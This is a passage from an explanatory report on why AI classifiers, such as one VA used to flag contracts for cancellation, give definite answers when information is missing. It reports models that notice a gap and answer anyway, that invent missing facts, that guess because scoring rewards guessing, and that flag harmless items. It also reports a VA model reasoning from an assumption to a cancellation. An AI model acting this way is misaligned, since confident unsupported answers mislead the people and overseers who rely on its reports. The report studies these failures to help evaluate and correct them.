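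A second experiment tested whether the family name was responsible. Rayeed and colleagues took 130 questions whose pages named the disease and made two edited versions of each page. One version deleted the sentences about the disease, and the other replaced the disease's name with the family name, leaving a vague clue. Abstention was 17.4 points lower with the vague clue, and this time all three models showed the drop. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, did not solve the problem. Neither did an instruction to abstain when the page gave only a broad category, because it raised abstention on every kind of page, including those that contained the answer.

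*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result in an earlier generation of models. The paper calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question definitively, whether or not anyone knows the correct answer in advance. Supplying retrieved text made models abstain less, even though the text was often insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 per cent of questions without any text and 52 per cent with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 per cent to 18.6 per cent. GPT-4o's rate barely changed.

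Models were also right in 35 to 62 per cent of the cases where the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from knowledge acquired in training and others from luck, particularly on yes/no questions. A contract classifier with two labels also gets some answers right by luck, which is one reason its accuracy is a poor measure of whether it had the information it needed. Joren and colleagues found that a separate model could judge directly whether the context was sufficient, agreeing with human labels on 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples.

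*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to VA's, unemployment-benefit cases with one to four essential facts missing. GPT 5.2 identified fewer cases as undecidable when fewer facts were missing. It identified 70 per cent of the cases with four missing facts, but only 30 per cent of the incomplete cases overall.

### Noticing that text is missing

A model has to notice that information is missing before it can reason about why. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by showing them poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software, alongside copies with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asking which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71.2 per cent on a measure that combines the share of missing lines it found with the share of its reported lines that were really missing. Three of the models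 were also asked to find stray lines inserted into poems and code, and scored at least 86 per cent.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate pieces of text to one another, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7 per cent on average, which supports that explanation without proving it. Llama 4 Maverick almost solved ClosureBench but averaged only 40.2 per cent on their test, so spotting a gap seems to be a separate skill from reasoning about one that someone has pointed out.

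These were models from 2025 or earlier, but the weakness has not disappeared. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models reviewing a list caught wrongly added members six to seven times as often as missing ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a model checked AI-written notes of medical consultations against the transcripts. On single notes, the best of eight scoring methods flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5 per cent of the perfect ones, a difference too small to be of much use. A prompt that made the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2 per cent of the perfect ones, although that run also allowed the model more reasoning.

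### Do stronger models do better?

CROWN-QA and CLADE used small models, and the models in *Sufficient Context* date from 2024. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested three flagship models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and the mid-tier Gemini 3.5 Flash. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, and models from the other providers judged whether each reply acknowledged that information was missing. Opus gave a confident, definite answer in 8 per cent of cases, Grok in 21, GPT-5.5 in 30 and Gemini in 33.

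These rates could be too low, because the judging models were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians on a sample of replies. They could also be too high, because some cuts to the messages removed nothing important. Afrasyab audited 33 shortened messages and found that 14 were still answerable.

The models ranked differently in a multiple-choice test. Afrasyab removed the patient's case from 300 exam questions, added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question", and noted in the prompt that one option might indicate insufficient information. Opus, the most careful model in conversation, chose a definite answer most often, at 22.3 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 17.7, Gemini at 12.7 and Grok at 8.7. A classifier's task is more like the exam than the conversation, so a model's caution in chat is weak evidence of how it will label records.

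These rates are far below Gemma-4-12B's 76 per cent over-closure rate, but the two are only loosely comparable. Afrasyab's tests measure whether a model answers when it lacks information, not whether it can tell a complete source from a partial one. A model that always abstained would have scored perfectly. The flagship models of July 2026 could still over-close on implied partial sources, and newer ones may do better.

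### A contract cut off after its first pages

The VA prompt's heading, "contract information", did not indicate that the text below it might be an extract. When a contract exceeded the 10,000-character limit, the model therefore saw a partial source whose incompleteness was at best implied. The CROWN-QA models did worst in this condition. The shortened contract also usually contained some relevant text, such as a vendor's name or a general description of services. If the CLADE result carries over to contracts, models would give more unsupported answers about a shortened contract than about a blank one. Those answers would also be harder to spot, because the written reasons would refer to real details.

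The right answer depends on the question as well as the text. Suppose that nothing in the text shown mentions medical equipment or VA's own staff:

| Text shown | Does the contract cover medical equipment? | Could VA's own staff do the work? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | Unknown |
| First 10,000 characters of a longer contract | Unknown, unless they include the full list of services | Unknown |
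| Whole contract, with attachments | No | Unknown |

Even the whole contract would not be enough to answer the question about staff because, like the main-track index, it is complete but covers the wrong scope. A higher character limit would have helped only with the question about equipment.

A single rule would not handle all of these cases. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) tells a model to call a claim refuted only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts it, and "insufficient" if the evidence is silent. This is a sound precaution for a shortened contract. For a whole contract with a full list of services, it would keep the model from concluding that an unlisted service is not included (under-closure), and the model would send someone to look for pages that don't exist.

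Software can detect some missing text without relying on the model's judgement, by comparing the document's length with the limit and adding a note when the text stops early. Results from AbsenceBench and CROWN-QA suggest that such a note would help, provided the prompt also explains what to do about missing text. Haiku's poor results on the drug labels show that a notice alone can achieve little.

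The more records are incomplete, the more cautious the prompt should be. Suppose a department has 1,000 contracts with no sign of patient care in the text shown, and the limit has cut 900 of them short. At Qwen's rates on the invented records, the rule alone would produce about 242 unsupported "no" answers and 13 needless "unknown" ones. Adding the instruction to prefer "unknown" would reduce the unsupported answers to about 117 and raise the needless ones to 31, which is worthwhile if a "no" can end a contract. If the limit had cut only 100 contracts short, the same instruction would prevent about 14 unsupported answers but cause about 157 more needless searches for missing pages.

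## Why do models answer when they could say the information is insufficient?

The VA prompt gave the model no way to abstain on a blank contract. Adding an insufficient-information label would help less than one might expect, because models often choose another answer even when such a label is available. How often they do so depends partly on what information is missing and partly on how developers trained the model.

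### An exam with the right answer removed

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 four-option multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They deleted the correct option from each question and added "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" at a random position. The models had to pick an option and state their confidence. Picking the new option counted as abstaining.

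| Model | Right on the original questions | Abstained when the right option was gone | Wrong, with stated confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 82.8% |

No model abstained in even 40 per cent of cases. Someone choosing at random among the four options would have abstained 25 per cent of the time, which is more often than GPT-5, Mistral or LLaMA did. (LLaMA's results contain an error somewhere, because the paper also gives its total rate of wrong answers as 79.8 per cent, which is lower than its rate of confident wrong answers.)

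These rates are less damning than they look, because the experiment did not remove any information about the patient or the disease. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, and the options are vitamin A, vitamin D, vitamin K and "insufficient information". The question contains everything needed to answer it, but the accurate reply, "none of these", is not an option. A model that can identify vitamin C as the answer has good reason to treat "insufficient information" as false too, which leaves it to choose among four false options.

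GPT-5 was probably in this position more often than the others, since it did best on the original questions. That could explain some of its low abstention rate, though GPT-4o knew nearly as many of the answers and abstained twice as often. GPT-5 also reported much lower confidence than the other models, averaging 69 per cent against GPT-4o's 86, and made the fewest confident errors. Because it expressed uncertainty in its confidence score while still choosing ordinary answers, an organisation that recorded only the label would miss that uncertainty.

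In another part of the study, the researchers left the correct option in place and added warnings to the prompt, the strongest of which was that the information might be "insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis". Accuracy and confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o's average confidence, for example, fell from 90.9 to 89.5 per cent. The questions were as complete as before, so models were right to disregard the warning, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

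Afrasyab's exam test, which deleted the patient's case, is closer to the problem of a blank contract. In that test, four newer models abstained far more often than the models in the answer-removal study. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so the difference in design may not explain the whole gap. Still, the answer-removal figures are a poor estimate of how often a model would label an empty record.

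### Questions with the facts removed

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested abstention much more broadly in *AbstentionBench*. They assembled 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer, and ran 20 models on them. Some of the questions have no known answer and others rest on a false premise. The most relevant ones leave out a necessary fact. For example, a question may ask how much medicine to give a dog and provide the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

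For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems from existing tests and deleted everything before the final question. A problem about a shopping trip, for instance, would be reduced to asking how much change the shopper received. This removes the facts needed to answer, so abstaining is the correct response.

Models' ability to abstain varied widely between datasets. They recognised nearly all the questions in one set about things nobody knows as unanswerable, but hardly ever abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions with details missing. When they did abstain, they were usually right to, so most of their errors came from answering when they should have abstained.

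Model size made almost no difference to abstention. The version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the one with 8 billion. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models that developers had built them from, and found that abstention was 24 per cent lower on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Allowing one of the models a longer trace raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse.

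Two pairs of models are a small sample, and all the models in the study date from early 2025 or earlier. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with six model families. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. The prompt had told every model that information might be missing and to abstain if it was, so not knowing that they could abstain does not explain the reasoning models' results.

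Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed responses from 83 of them. People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, and every reasoning model abstained less reliably than they did. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to point out the problem in a written reply.

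The same difference limits what we can predict about a classifier from either study. A model that writes freely can abstain by adding a caveat or asking for the missing fact, and another model then has to judge whether the reply counts as an abstention. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its abstentions are easy to count, but it cannot give a partial answer.

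### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model may fail to detect that information is missing, or it may detect the gap and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning traces that expressed uncertainty followed by definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally detect, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't.

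In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave incomplete questions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Another model checked separately whether each reasoning trace mentioned that information was missing and whether the final answer abstained. DeepSeek noticed the gap in 45.3 per cent of cases but abstained in only 18.6 per cent. Qwen noticed it in 52.9 per cent and abstained in 21.1 per cent. Both models therefore answered about 60 per cent of the questions they had identified as incomplete.

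Gu and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was a prompt that told the model to check that it had all the necessary information before reasoning further, and to say explicitly if it did not. The other was a training method called Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model learns to write a verdict first, "answerable" or "unanswerable", and to stop immediately if the verdict is "unanswerable". They first trained the models on 1,091 example responses in this format, then used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own attempts and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Part of the reward was for making the final response match the verdict.

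The table divides the incomplete questions by outcome, and its last column shows the effect on complete ones.

| Model and remedy | Gap not noticed | Noticed, but answered | Abstained | Complete questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no remedy | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
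| Qwen, no remedy | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen, prompt | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Both remedies nearly eliminated the cases in which a model noticed that information was missing and answered anyway. For Judge-Then-Solve, this is less impressive than it looks, because the training rewarded stopping immediately after an "unanswerable" verdict. Failure to notice the gap was harder to fix. Qwen still missed it in 27 per cent of cases with either the prompt or the extra training, whereas DeepSeek gained much more from training.

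The prompt is more practical for an organisation that buys access to a model and can't retrain it. It roughly tripled abstention in both models, but the share of complete questions answered correctly fell by about three percentage points. Kirichenko and colleagues also raised abstention with a system prompt that described when a model should not answer, although they doubted it would correct the underlying weakness.

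Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models generally identified the gap within the first quarter of the trace, then kept going, sometimes trying to supply the missing fact. Given a problem that omitted the number of students on a campus, a model might suggest a common figure and calculate with it.

The VA model's reason for cancelling the ceiling-lift contract has the same structure: a statement that evidence is lacking, then an assumption, then a definite conclusion. If that reason reflects how the model chose its label, adding an insufficient-information label might not have been enough to prevent the error.

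### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes guessing by language models to how people score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Guessing raises a model's average score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Students guess on multiple-choice exams for the same reason.

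Suppose a test included 100 blank contracts, each with a correct label of "munchable" or "not munchable". A model that guessed at random would get about 50 right. A model that reported every document as missing would score zero and look like the worse classifier.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. They choose a confidence threshold *t* and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

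*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above *t*. If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2.) The average score for answering is then *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 | Score for abstaining |
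|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

The coin-tossing classifier would now lose about 100 points on the blank contracts, and the one that abstained would still have zero.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a reply containing factual errors. A follow-up article in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and was right on 20.6 per cent of the questions and wrong on 76.8 per cent. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 per cent, wrong on 20.8 per cent, and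 abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of less than a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

GPT-5-mini was less accurate largely because of its caution. When both models were told that abstaining would earn nothing and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5 per cent of the questions and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

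Kalai and colleagues also trace false answers to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated model will invent at least about a fifth of birthdays before any further training. A missing contract is a different problem from a fact the model never properly learned, because nobody expects the model to know the contract from training, but the scoring argument applies to both.

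The algebra shows what an ideal test-taker would do under each scoring rule, but not that scoring made real models reluctant to abstain. Scoring could have had that effect only if developers trained or selected models according to such scores. Kalai and colleagues describe this as general practice but don't measure its effect. Experiments that change the reward during training provide more direct evidence.

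### What the reward teaches

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually trains models on problems with checkable answers. If every training problem is solvable, abstaining never earns a reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard training could reduce the rate at which models declined unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80 per cent. Making unanswerable problems 10 per cent of the training material largely restored the models' willingness to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

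Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar effect in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. Abstention generally improved in the early stages, when the models learned from example responses and from people's preferences between responses. It then declined in the last stage, which used reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

For questions with missing context, though, the sharpest drop in Tülu 3 came at the first of these stages, when the model was learning from example responses and its answers were not being scored as right or wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included few incomplete questions, so the training data rarely showed a response declining to answer one. Scoring is therefore at most part of the explanation for these questions, which are the kind most like a blank contract.

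Reinforcement learning can also increase abstention if the model is rewarded for abstaining when information is missing. Besides Judge-Then-Solve, Gu and colleagues tried a simpler method, training on a mix of complete and incomplete questions. The model earned one point for abstaining on an incomplete question or answering a complete one correctly, lost a point for abstaining on a complete question, and got zero for any other response. Abstention on incomplete questions rose from 18.6 to 52.7 per cent for DeepSeek and from 21.1 to 63.6 per cent for Qwen.

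Even that reward favours answering when the model is moderately uncertain whether the question is complete. Let *q* be the probability that the question is incomplete, and suppose the model would get 90 per cent of complete questions right. Abstaining earns *q* − (1 − *q*) on average, and answering earns 0.9(1 − *q*), so abstaining is better only when *q* is above about 0.66. A model that estimated *q* at slightly over 0.5 would still score better by answering. The penalty for needless abstention is useful, however, because without it a model could earn points by declining whenever a question looked difficult.

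Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping once they had found the gap. If a trace has *n* sentences and first identifies missing information in sentence *k*, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

A correct abstention receives 1 point if the reasoning trace identifies the gap in sentence 10 and stops there, but 0.625 if the trace continues to 40 sentences before abstaining. Across four small models, training with this reward raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by 17.5 percentage points in the main results (the abstract gives 14.7 per cent) and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. Rewarding correct responses without a bonus for stopping early also improved abstention. About 60 per cent of the training questions were unanswerable, so abstaining was often the correct response.

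In these experiments, models abstained more when training rewarded it and less when it did not, which supports the central idea of the scoring argument. However, the experiments used fairly small open models and short training runs. Outsiders cannot repeat them on the leading commercial models because the developers do not publish enough about their training.

### Has greater capability helped?

A more capable model knows more, so it has fewer reasons to abstain on a test of knowledge, but it may not be better at recognising the questions it can't answer. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA. Their Nature article reports each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1 point per error. Subtracting the second from the first gives the error rate. The figures below are derived from these results and are approximate because of rounding.

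| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstentions as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 52% |

The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, abstained least often when it didn't have the right answer, and the least accurate model abstained most often. Gemini 3 Pro still had the lowest error rate because it answered so many more questions correctly. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers did not design the test as a fair comparison between them.

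The prompts used for this table did not mention a penalty for wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues stated one, the models generally abstained more as it rose, but they still answered too often. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

Later results are mixed at best. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, reached 57 per cent accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. This was a record at the time, according to the website Live in the Future, but the model had a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. If that rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37 per cent of the test and abstained on about 6 per cent. It would score 20 points out of 100 with a penalty of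 1 point per wrong answer, and −54 with a penalty of 3.

Greater capability has therefore reduced errors mainly by leaving fewer gaps in what models know. This helps little when a contract is blank, because general knowledge doesn't tell a model what a missing document contains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly argues that some questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or its ability to search and reason, although a model can always abstain.

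Tests that remove facts from the prompt are more relevant to classifiers than tests of knowledge, and their results are more mixed. AbstentionBench found almost no benefit from model size. The flagship models in Afrasyab's exam test abstained in most cases, much better than the older models did on MediQ, but the tests are too different to show how much of that is progress. Some of the larger models in ClosureBench answered "unknown" too often when the prompt declared the record complete. An organisation can't infer from a model's general ability how it will treat an empty record.

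### Why this does not explain cancellation

The scoring argument explains why a model might label a blank contract when it could abstain, but not why it would choose "munchable". When errors and abstentions both score zero, the best guess is the label more likely to be right, which depends on how probable the model rates each label for contracts in general. If it rated VA as likely to need most of its contracts, its best answer for every blank contract would be "not munchable".

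Penalizing errors doesn't change this if every error carries the same penalty. With a penalty of 3 points per error, wrongly cancelling ceiling-lift maintenance counts the same as paying for an unnecessary website contract for another month. The penalty can make a model less likely to guess, but it doesn't make the model more careful about cancelling than about keeping.

The experiments on abstention can't settle the matter either, because they measure how often models guess on questions where a guess in one direction does no more harm than a guess in the other. For example, choosing vitamin A on an exam is no more drastic than choosing vitamin D, and making up the number of students on a campus doesn't put anyone's contract at risk.

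## Do models that must guess lean towards the drastic option?

When a model labels a blank contract, the label can't come from the contract. It has to come from the model's training and the rest of the prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chances of two possibilities. If VA could do without one contract in ten, the odds that a given contract is wasteful are 1 to 9. After someone reads the record,

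posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of waste before reading the record, and the posterior odds are the odds after reading it. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is how many times as common such a record is among wasteful contracts as among needed ones. Suppose a record describing minor website changes is 18 times as common among wasteful contracts. The odds of waste become 1/9 × 18, or 2 to 1. If blank records are equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. A guess of "not munchable" would then be right for nine in ten contracts with blank records.

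A blank record can itself be evidence. Suppose the software fails to extract text from 6 per cent of wasteful contracts and 2 per cent of needed ones, perhaps because the wasteful ones are older and exist only as scans. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the odds of waste triple to 1 to 3. But needed contracts could just as easily fail more often, if long clinical contracts with many attachments cause more failures. A model can't tell which is true from one blank record, and neither can anyone else until somebody finds and reads a sample of the missing documents. Michigan's fraud software in effect treated an unanswered questionnaire as very strong evidence of fraud.

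A language model calculates a probability for each label it might write, given everything in the prompt. It doesn't store its prior odds as a number someone could look up. When the record is blank, the probability of each label depends partly on what the prompt implies about contracts in general. If a model interpreted the VA prompt as a presumption of waste, as Coglianese did, it would start from high odds that any contract is wasteful.

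The probability also depends on label bias, a tendency towards one label for reasons unrelated to the item, such as the label's place in a list. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models multiple-choice opinion questions. The models chose the first option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 36.8 per cent expected by chance. Opinion questions and blank records both lack a correct answer to counteract this bias.

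### Measuring the lean with an empty input

In 2021, several years before the VA tool, Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to measure label bias called contextual calibration. As *RBCorr* (2026) describes the method, the researcher replaces the item with text that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and averages the probabilities the model gives each label. The researcher then divides each real item's probabilities by these averages. The table gives an invented example.

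| | Munchable | Not munchable |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for an empty input | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities for a real contract | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real contract divided by empty input | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The model's probabilities favour cancelling this contract, but less strongly than they favour cancelling when the model is given no contract. The contract's text therefore counted against cancellation, and the correction changes the label.

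*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method assumes an empty input should ideally make every label equally likely. That assumption is odd for contracts if VA needs nine in ten of them. The correction also does little for a blank record. Dividing the empty input's probabilities by themselves gives each label 50 per cent, so a confident wrong answer becomes a tie that something else has to break. For a blank contract, measuring the model's probabilities is more useful than correcting them, because it shows which label the model defaults to.

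Later work found that "N/A" is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a model judging whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model leans towards saying yes. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaced "N/A" with random words drawn from the task's own texts, but *Batch Calibration* reports that random words could skew the estimate too. It instead estimates the bias from the model's average prediction over a batch of real items. If most of the contracts in the batch deserve the same label, this method could mistake that majority for a bias.

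*TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) tested contextual and batch calibration on models that classified five-line extracts from the logs of supercomputers and other large systems as normal or anomalous. Neither correction consistently improved the balance of predictions across different ways of prompting.

Patel and colleagues also warn that the F1 score, a common measure, can hide a classifier's bias towards one answer. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of anomalies that the classifier catches. Half of the extracts were anomalous, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would be right in half its flags and catch every anomaly, for an F1 of 0.67. Mistral-Small-22B averaged 0.644 and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.560. If these are averages over the four sets of logs, as seems likely, both models scored lower than they would have by always answering "anomaly".

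### Poor discrimination and a low bar

A classifier can flag too many items because it can't tell them apart or because it flags on weak evidence. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the two. It treats each item as producing a score for how strongly the evidence favours a flag. The classifier flags every item whose score clears a bar. If *H* is the share of wasteful contracts it flags and *F* is the share of needed ones it flags, then

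discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bar: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve: 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A *c* of zero means a neutral bar, and a negative *c* means a low one. The table applies these measures to 1,000 contracts, 100 of them wasteful.

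| Classifier | *d′* | *c* | Wasteful contracts flagged | Needed contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good discrimination, neutral bar | 2 | 0 | 84 of 100 | 143 of 900 |
| Poor discrimination, neutral bar | 1 | 0 | 69 of 100 | 278 of 900 |
| Good discrimination, low bar | 2 | −1 | 98 of 100 | 450 of 900 |

Poor discrimination nearly doubles the false positives without any lean towards flagging. Even the best of these classifiers produces 143 false positives and only 16 false negatives, because needed contracts are much more common than wasteful ones. A count of false positives therefore isn't enough to establish that a model leans towards the drastic option. We also need to know how many wasteful contracts it caught and how common such contracts were.

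Blank contracts all produce the same score, whatever the missing documents contained. Discrimination among them is zero and no improvement in the model's judgement can raise it, so only the bar matters. The best position for the bar depends on the cost of each error. A classifier should flag an item when

posterior odds > cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative

If wrongly cancelling a contract does five times as much harm as wrongly keeping one, a blank record justifies cancellation only if more than five in six of all contracts are wasteful. But if a flag only sends someone to look for the file, and a needless search does a twentieth as much harm as overlooking waste, flagging is justified when the odds of waste exceed 1 to 20. At prior odds of 1 to 9, the classifier should then flag every contract with a blank record. In defending the tool, Lavingia treats its flags roughly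 as prompts to look for the file.

A model that expects most contracts to be wasteful and a model that treats overlooking waste as the worse mistake would both mark a blank contract "munchable", so an observer can't tell them apart from the labels alone.

### Security flaws rated too urgent

The broadest test of over-flagging comes from computer security. Organisations learn of more software vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, so analysts rank them. In one ranking method, developed by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Carnegie Mellon University, analysts answer four questions, including whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether they could automate the attack. A decision tree converts the answers into one of four instructions: "Track", "Track*" (watch more closely), "Attend" or "Act" (fix immediately).

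Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, gave 384 real vulnerabilities to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They used twelve prompt styles and three imaginary organisations (a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre), and ran every combination three times. They compared the resulting instructions with those derived from CISA's ratings.

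All four models were too urgent more often than they were not urgent enough. Gemini answered correctly in about 22,200 of roughly 41,500 attempts and was too urgent in about 11,900. The other three were too urgent more often than they were right.

Much of this could come from the models being poor at telling the levels apart. Most of the reference instructions were "Track", the lowest level, so any mistake on one of those is too urgent. A program that chose among the four levels at random would also appear to lean towards urgency. For the power plant, agreement between the models and the reference ranged from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models sometimes assigned the two urgent levels more often than the two lower ones, which suggests they also had a low threshold for urgency, but the published results don't separate the two causes.

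Also, the models only answered the four questions, and ordinary software determined the action by running their answers through the decision tree. A model could rate each factor slightly too high without any bias towards urgent fixes, and the tree could turn these errors into an instruction to act. The models were inexpensive even when the study appeared, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

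### Harmless comments flagged as toxic

A model's threshold for choosing the drastic option is easier to see in content moderation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, collected online comments that human annotators had judged harmless and asked models whether each was toxic. They also asked GPT-4o to rate toxicity from 1 to 5. The table gives GPT-4o's results for 28,619 harmless comments from news websites, none of which contained an offensive word.

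| Rule for flagging a comment | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o rates it 3 or higher | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o answers "yes" when asked if it is toxic | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o rates it 4 or higher | 0.9% |

Moving the cut-off by one point changed the false-positive rate about seventeenfold with the same model and the same comments, so whoever sets the cut-off can make the moderation strict or lenient. With a yes/no question, the cut-off is in effect built into the model's answer, and here it fell somewhere between ratings of 3 and 4.

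Every comment was harmless, so these figures don't measure how much toxic material GPT-4o would have missed. Without knowing that, it is hard to call a rate of 5.6 per cent high or low. Wang and colleagues compared eleven models. The commercial ones flagged fewer harmless comments than the open-source ones, and larger models generally flagged fewer than smaller ones from the same group.

Some of the false positives resemble the ceiling-lift decision. GPT-3.5 Turbo classed the comment "Yes you are." as toxic, though the comment doesn't show what the writer was replying to. Wang and colleagues asked models to imagine who had probably written such comments and in what situation. The models imagined settings such as political arguments and conspiracy theories more often for comments they had wrongly flagged than for comments they had correctly passed. The researchers do not treat these imagined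 scenes as the models' real reasons.

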